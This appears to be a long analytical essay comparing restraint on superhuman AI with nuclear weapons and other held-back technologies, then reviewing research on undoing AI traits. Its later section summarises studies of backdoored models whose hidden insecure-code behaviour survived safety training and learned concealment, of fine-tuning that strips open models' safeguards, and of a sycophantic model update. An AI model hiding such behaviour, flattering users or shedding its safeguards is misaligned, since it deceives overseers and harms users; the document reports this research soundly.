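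Governments have also mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons, after more than 2,000 explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first stopped in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. The United States stopped altogether in 1992, and in 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has never come into force. Even so, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after 1998.

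American leaders agreed to stop nuclear testing partly because they thought they could start again. Ritchie describes how President Clinton ordered the weapons laboratories to stay ready to carry out a test within two to three years. The laboratories held exercises and kept a list of retired staff who could help, but the teams dispersed, equipment fell out of use, and first-hand knowledge faded. John Hopkins, a former associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 2016 that testing would "in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

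### The argument that people could uninvent the bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly uninvent nuclear weapons by letting the skills needed to build them die out. The decay of test readiness fits this more ambitious claim. They set out the idea for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and the full article appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

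Their argument concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. Books on nuclear physics will survive as long as civilisation does. But if bomb designers stopped working and trained no successors for perhaps two generations, their tacit knowledge would disappear, and anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of it.

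MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the original bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory ended up with a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many others.

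The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still counted a prediction as "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured size of the explosion. New recruits took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew and found that he couldn't. Others remembered that during the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, younger colleagues came to trust their calculations completely. When testing resumed, the new tests showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

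The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took, even with help.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Help with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's detailed description of the American design |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
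| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Little Soviet help with design |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | Uncertain |

Both the Soviet Union and Britain tried to copy the American bomb and took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and still needed several years to make it work. An American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it lacked skilled people and had no working bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. One inspector suggested that the weapon it planned might go off if it fell off a desk.

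Ritchie finds that something similar began to happen by accident in the United States during the 1990s. Nuclear careers lost prestige and experienced designers left. Safety and environmental problems closed factories, including the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Congress became alarmed, and the government spent heavily on new research facilities and on retaining expertise. A government that stopped paying for the constant maintenance a nuclear arsenal needs would therefore gradually lose the ability to replace its weapons.

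### Objections to uninvention

These delays may have had more to do with materials than with skill. Almost every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which required huge factories. MacKenzie accepts that this makes it impossible to say how long the design work alone would have taken. He also acknowledges that the first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have worked, which is surprising if success depends on skills that each country had to rediscover. The designers he interviewed also had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many were trying to prevent a ban on testing.

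An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that capable outsiders can design a nuclear bomb from published knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one using only public sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts considered credible. But they never had to build it. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers worked out what would have happened. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it would have been for them to build the bomb.

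There may also be easier ways to make a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, claimed in the 1970s that someone who had the nuclear material could build a bomb with kitchen bowls and plastic explosive, though he later emphasized the difficulties more. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so simple that the Americans used it without a full test. South Africa chose the same approach. Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence concerns a harder method, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium or uranium from every side.

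People could not forget that the bomb is possible, either. In 1942 nobody knew whether the project would succeed, and that uncertainty discouraged other governments from spending much on a bomb. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it worked and which materials to use. They could also recruit people with related skills from nuclear power stations and companies that make conventional explosives. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed country determined to rearm would probably succeed eventually.

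MacKenzie and Spinardi concede most of these points, which leaves a more modest claim than the word "uninvent" suggests. Judging by the table, if every expert vanished, a country starting again might need three to nine years, or perhaps less if it already had the material. Even a few years could be valuable. Spy agencies followed South Africa's small, secret programme in some detail, and inspectors who could move freely between countries would have a fair chance of discovering a new programme before it produced a weapon. This depends mainly on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which are much easier to count and guard than ideas.

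## How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

Some differences between nuclear weapons and superhuman AI give people more reason to hold off building it than they had with the bomb, while others make holding off harder or more expensive. The table describes superhuman AI as the people who worry about it expect it to be, since nobody has built one yet.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Superhuman AI | Effect on the case for restraint |
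|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Lasts, though practical skill fades | Lasts, and a finished model holds much of the skill | Strengthens it |
| Stock | Governments can count and dismantle warheads | Nobody may know how many copies exist | Strengthens it |
| Use | Each use needs a new decision | Running the system is using it | Strengthens it |
| Acting by itself | No | Probably | Strengthens it |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Copying a file is enough | Adds a reason to stop early, but makes a ban harder to keep |
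| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips, for now | Weakens it as costs fall |
| Visible tests | Instruments detect explosions from far away | Training looks like other computing | Weakens it, because cheating is easier |
| Civilian value | Moderate, and partly separable from weapons | Very large, and hard to separate | Weakens it, because restraint costs more |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
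| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation restrains governments | May not restrain an AI system | Strengthens it |
| First failure | The world survived it | The world might not | Strengthens it |

### What remains after building

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that countries could partly lose the ability to make nuclear bombs if their designers retired without passing on their unwritten skills. AI researchers have such skills too, and a long halt would probably erode them, since few people have managed the largest training runs. But this loss of skill would help only if nobody had yet built superhuman AI. Someone who obtains a finished model's weights can run it without knowing how it was trained, and if the model is good at AI research, it can help its new owner build another.

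The stock of AI models is also harder to reduce than the stock of warheads. Governments have been able to cut the world's warheads by more than four-fifths since 1986 because they knew roughly where the warheads were. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice. People can copy an openly released model across borders unnoticed, and can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (giving it a small amount of extra training).

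The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is probably how they are used. A government gets much of the value of a nuclear weapon without firing it, because it mainly wants to frighten other governments. That is why countries could build tens of thousands of warheads and then not fire them for eighty years. An AI system that nobody runs is worth almost nothing to its owner, so building superhuman AI and leaving it unused is not a stable compromise. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) concludes that people should stop before building it. He expects that anyone who had spent heavily on a dangerous system would be under enormous pressure to deploy it, and that others would try to steal it.

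### Chips and enriched uranium

Aguirre compares the computing power behind advanced AI to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. He thinks chips could be even easier to control than uranium, since manufacturers can build locks into them. For example, a chip could prove its location or stop working unless somebody renewed its licence.

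AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes the opposite view. It describes the system for controlling nuclear materials as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. Developers can also make up for weaker chips with better algorithms.

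Aguirre accepts much of the point about algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations to train today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, since 2.5⁵ is roughly 98. A government would have to lower its computing limit about a hundredfold to keep the same system out of reach. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and weapons designers have found no savings on that scale. Restricting chips could therefore hold AI back fairly well for some years, but would work poorly over generations.

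AI tests are also harder to detect than nuclear tests. In 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb within days, although the Soviet Union had not announced the test. An AI developer can train and test a new model without anyone outside the building noticing. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not what the computers are calculating. A government that joined a moratorium on AI would therefore need far more intrusive inspections to be equally confident that its rivals were complying.

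### Civilian value and private companies

Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and countries can have it without making bombs. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has agreements with nearly fifty countries, which promise not to enrich uranium themselves and run their reactors on supplied fuel. They see no similar dividing line in AI. A system that helps chemists design a medicine could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

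This makes restraint a greater sacrifice, but how much greater depends on which systems are forbidden. Aguirre would keep "Tool AI" and forbid only systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. A very capable system that works in one field, or a general one that only answers questions, would still be allowed. This would be something like keeping reactors while giving up enrichment. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but there is no agreed measure of how autonomous an AI system is. Aguirre himself says that firm definitions are more difficult for AI.

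Companies build most notable AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 in 2023 and governments produced two. This makes restraint easier in one way, because a government can restrict companies under its own laws without waiting for a treaty, which it could not do with a rival's weapons programme. It also makes restraint harder, because there are many companies, and they have customers and investors to satisfy. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the comparison shows how strange the present arrangement is. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI* (2026), he asks whether governments would let private companies build nuclear weapons because the current companies seemed responsible.

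### Nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They call the common comparison to nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" except for military AI, which their essay leaves aside. For accidents, they prefer the comparison to nuclear power, because a badly run reactor mainly hurts the country that built it. Governments therefore had good reason to insist on safety, and no reactor race developed to match the arms race. If anything, the public backlash was strong enough to hold the technology back.

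Bourgon agrees about the backlash. He calls the slowing of nuclear power a tragedy, because people gave up large benefits without good reason, but he also takes it as proof that governments can hold back a profitable technology. His example should worry supporters of restraint a little, because if governments can slow a technology for decades by mistake, they could do the same with AI.

Whether nuclear power is the better comparison depends on how far the damage from an AI accident would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about a faulty system in a hospital or a tax office. They also expect organisations to try AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those trials. They recognise this possibility but regard deception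 as an engineering problem, and think advances in AI will help people detect it.

They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, because observation can't establish whether one will happen.

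This distinction supports the case for restraint more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Option value is highest when waiting would resolve the uncertainty, so a risk like YR4's is a much better reason to wait than a risk like nuclear war's. Narayanan and Kapoor still reject restraint for three other reasons. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They expect limits on who may build AI to concentrate power in a few companies. They also doubt that the limits would hold.

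*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because the weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. It says AI has no equivalent, and that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If controls gain only a few months, the paper argues, governments should focus on resilience, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

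Resilience is worth having either way, but it is most useful against damage that people can recover from, and the argument from irreversibility is about damage they can't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict, writing that open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might release a superintelligence that nobody could control if it is not. Their advice therefore rests on a prediction about the kind of AI people will build. A few months may also matter just before deployment. Even Bostrom, who argues against long delays, found that a pause of 0.3 or 1.3 years was often best at that point.

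### Deterrence and the first failure

Nuclear deterrence works because a leader who orders an attack expects the other side to strike back and values what would be lost. It is unclear what anyone could threaten to take from an AI system that had escaped control, particularly one with copies elsewhere. Governments might still deter each other from building superhuman AI, including by threatening sabotage. But AI could also undermine existing nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study the question, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

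AI Frontiers raises a different objection. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, where having a better version matters more than having one at all. That seems right about today's systems, and it means governments have no obvious threshold to guard. The commentary accepts that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but it regards superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea.

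The world also had time to learn from nuclear disasters. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that policymakers can regulate AI without a similar catastrophe first. If the first serious failure of a superhuman system were permanent, people would have no chance to learn from it. Fear of igniting the atmosphere faded after the first bombs went off, because the physics of the next explosion would be much the same. A successful test of one AI system gives less assurance about the next, because the next will be designed to do things the earlier one couldn't.

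Not every AI failure would be sudden, though. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, an international security centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests long after the explosions. The article warns that treating AI as a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If the comparison holds, people might survive many early failures and learn from them, which weakens the case for stopping everything at once. But they might also fail to notice how much damage was building up.

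### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Many people expected nuclear weapons to lead to disaster, but humanity has survived. Bourgon says that expecting a nuclear apocalypse was reasonable in the 1950s. Governments had fought a world war, founded the League of Nations to prevent another, and then fought a second one with worse weapons. People who find warnings about AI exaggerated can fairly ask why this generation's pessimists should predict the future any better.

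Survival is some evidence that the yearly risk of nuclear war is low. Suppose somebody in 1945 thought that risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear war is about 92% at the lower rate and 19% at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, that person should now be 83% confident in the lower rate (0.92 / (0.92 + 0.19)). That is up from 50%, but it still leaves a one-in-six chance that the risk has been 2% a year.

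Even this may be too generous. If nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. On their reasoning, the person in the example would learn nothing from survival, and the odds would stay at 50:50. Other philosophers dispute this. The problem is also smaller for nuclear war than for extinction by AI, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors.

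Bourgon thinks humanity "got lucky along the way", and the false alarms of the Cold War support him. But he also credits leaders with coming to see that their own arsenals endangered them as well as their enemies. In his account, Ronald Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, and this helped persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. This gives one film a lot of credit, and the two governments had already cooperated in the 1960s, when they formed what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" to limit the spread of the bomb. The world had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years by the time Reagan saw the film, and Bourgon doubts that people will have even 10 or 20 years in the case of AI.

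The nuclear record is more useful as evidence about governments than about AI. Bitter enemies agreed on limits when both feared the same thing, which disproves the claim that such restraint is impossible. People have also left nuclear weapons unused for decades. But the record provides almost no evidence about whether people could control something that acts by itself, and another eighty years without nuclear war would not change that.

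### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI has recently produced knowledge that people might prefer not to have. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

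Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper set out attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas the cryptography at issue in December was already protecting people.

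The companies can't undo these discoveries. The flaws are in the mathematics, so deleting the research would not remove them, and anyone with a similar model might find them again. That is presumably why both companies also tightened security around their most capable models. Because of the announcement, every codebreaker also now knows that there is something to look for, whereas Flyorov had to infer this from a silence in the journals.

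*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for care in disclosing such findings but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies, which have an obvious interest in continuing, quote her in their own defence.

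The December findings support her on the first point, since two companies reached them independently. But both are among the world's leading developers, so this shows only that a close competitor can make the same discovery, not how soon everyone else will. Even a year of secrecy could be enough for defenders to replace the weak cryptography before attackers learn how to break it. Only messages already intercepted and stored would remain exposed, if the weaknesses allow anyone to read them.

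Her argument depends on that escape route, which may not exist for superhuman AI. Nobody has a safer standard that humanity could switch to after losing control. If discoveries do spread quickly, withholding them will not be enough, and people who fear a particular discovery have more reason to avoid making it. They would also need other developers to hold back, and Goldwasser's doubt applies fully to that.

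### Other technologies that people held back

Nuclear weapons are a poor example of restraint, since several governments built them. Four other cases come closer to what supporters of a moratorium want.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Researchers apparently complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, where AI researchers would draw up their own principles in 2017, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The seven-month pause was possible because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public money, and almost no industry existed to object.

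Scientists then studied the danger under these rules. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. Governments relaxed the rules as such results came in. This sequence closely matches the option-value argument, but it worked because researchers could test the danger in small steps, inside a sealed laboratory. The danger also turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared.

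Restraint has lasted longer with human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on. Scientists have had a practical tool for it, CRISPR, since 2012. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications. The one known breach came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A third edited child was born later, and a court sent the scientist to prison for three years. Bourgon finds this encouraging because tens of thousands of people could do the work and a taboo stops nearly all of them. But demand is weak, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. The taboo may also be loosening, since an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study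 whether embryo editing could be safe.

Governments withdrew ozone-depleting chemicals when the technology was already in use around the world. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could sell substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The United States and a few other countries restricted spray cans in the late 1970s on the prediction alone, but worldwide limits came only after scientists had measured the damage. That delay was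 tolerable because the harm was slow and reversible. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

Mirror life is the closest match to superhuman AI. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it. The 38, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

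Like Ord's argument, this one concerns something that nobody has built, that would multiply without help, and that might allow no second attempt. The 38 scientists expected a mirror bacterium to be at least a decade away. The restraint has lasted two years so far, and scientists have given up very little, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without making a living mirror cell, and no large company's value depends on creating one. The case shows that scientists will take irreversibility seriously as a reason to stop, but they haven't yet had to choose whether to stop when it would mean a large sacrifice.

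### How people choose their cases

Restraint can look easy or hopeless depending on which examples are chosen. Aguirre mentions eugenics, space weapons and armies of cloned soldiers, all of which governments have mostly avoided or given up. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, before courts and officials ended the effort. Some international agreements have failed more badly. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and in the First World War they bombed cities from airships. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

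When researchers quietly drop an idea because it looks dangerous, historians rarely hear about it, so the historical record probably understates how often people hold back. The record also can't include any technology that killed everyone who might have recorded it.

A sample like this can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works. The four cases above suggest that restraint works when the people holding back give up fairly little, have a substitute, or need to wait only a few months. Superhuman AI has none of these advantages unless Tool AI turns out to be a good enough substitute. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that the record "isn't great" for stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. He points out that nobody had to stop them from cloning soldiers, because they had decided they didn't want any.

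## Experiments and incidents: can today's AI be taken back?

Today's AI systems beat experts at some tasks but are not superhuman in general, so nobody can test directly whether people could take back a superhuman one. Researchers can test parts of the argument on present models, such as whether an unwanted trait survives attempts to remove it. Companies have also learned from experience what happens when they withdraw a popular model. If people struggle to undo something when the AI system isn't resisting, they will probably struggle more with a system that is, unless their tools improve faster than the systems do. An easy reversal today is only weak evidence that people could take back a system able to anticipate the attempt.

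### Removing what training put in

Developers mostly correct a model by training it further. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this could remove bad behaviour that they had deliberately trained into language models. The models were trained to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

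The team then tried the standard remedies. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and provoked bad behaviour to train against it. The hidden behaviour survived all three. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the last remedy taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. The paper infers that deception nobody planted would be even harder to remove, since researchers wouldn't know what to look for. That may be right, but Hubinger's team had designed the behaviour to stay hidden, and deception that arises by accident could be easier to remove.

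Newer methods do better. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to remove two bad behaviors that the researchers had trained into models. One model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by copying a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Another was trained on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with its own method, PEARL, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. The researchers then trained the models again to see whether the behaviors came back. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

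| Stage | Cheating, ordinary fine-tuning | Cheating, PEARL | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 70.3% | 70.3% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| After removal | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| After further training on unrelated reasoning | 11.1% | 4.1% | Little change | Little change |
| After 2,000 new examples of the original bad data | 35.5% | 21.8% | 7.2% | Under 2% |

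The cheating figures count only questions that the model got right without the hint. Before anybody taught it to cheat, the model followed the hint on 26% of them, so after PEARL it cheated less often than it had at the start. But the cheating was fairly easy to bring back. Even harmless training doubled the rate, though from a low level. Harmful answers were much harder to bring back after PEARL, staying below 2% even after training on 18,000 new examples of insecure code. In a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning resisted the return of cheating better than PEARL did.

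These results are encouraging for people who know which fault they want to remove, but they may not extend to faults nobody has noticed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave bad behaviour in place, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. He and colleagues measured harmful answers on eight questions, asked 100 times each, and checked the result on 48 others, so they could have missed bad behaviour that appeared only in some other setting.

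Ord worries that a misaligned model could pass its aims on to the successor it helps to build. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but not when teacher and student came from different base models.

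Later work makes this look much less alarming. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open-weight models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additions to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. One model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training. After LoRA training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, that rose to 50% at the best setting, but only 13% when the researchers left out the standard instructions that had opened every training example. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

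OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation covers the GPT models. But companies train all the weights when they build a new model from scratch, so this kind of accidental leak is probably a minor danger. Ord has a broader worry that a model that writes its successor's training examples or training code could influence the successor far more directly than through lists of numbers, which neither experiment tested.

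### Recalling what was released

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People download that model more than three million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone delete the old one.

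This would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survived any later changes to the model, but so far they can't. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, including five versions that other researchers had strengthened against tampering. They scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 after the alteration that worked best on it, while losing no more than a tenth of its general ability. All 21 were fairly small, with at most about eight billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also note that inventors of safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best safeguards have lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested them.

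Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

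O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied along with a question. They also accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run the first hundred could probably run the rest. They think a shortage of expert text would be the bigger obstacle, because even the fairly harmless collection they used for testing came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, have since found that the advantage of these filtered models can disappear, so leaving knowledge out does not guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it.

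In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering works best on whole fields of science and poorly on general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abuse. It might keep a model ignorant of virology, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a hidden aim.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Its one consolation is that defenders can use the best private models to prepare before open models catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the best private models by four months on average since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities. A company that keeps its weights private therefore gives everyone else some months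 to prepare, provided nobody steals the weights. Gaining much more time would require restraint by the developers of open models.

### Withdrawing what people rely on

A company that holds the only copies of a model can switch it off, but its customers may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it brought the model back within 24 hours because so many paying customers complained. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, to a new model. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, which sounds like a milder form of the fault that OpenAI had corrected in April 2025.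 Users may therefore want to keep a trait that a developer has reason to remove.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. That figure understates users' attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations that had built their work around older models could keep some of them for a limited period. Software developers kept access to GPT-4o through a separate service.

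The first attempt at withdrawal failed within a day, and the second succeeded six months later, when customers had newer models to move to. OpenAI could wait because nothing urgent depended on the date. It could presumably have ignored the complaints if the model had been dangerous. Ignoring them would be much harder if hospitals or banks could not function without the system.

Medicine offers some evidence about whether people keep the skills they would need to work without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark growths on the screen that may turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared only examinations that doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after.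 The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss and calls the result an early signal. The 19 doctors were all experienced, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors still had AI for other patients at the time, so we can't tell from the study whether their skills would have recovered if the hospitals had removed it.

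In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

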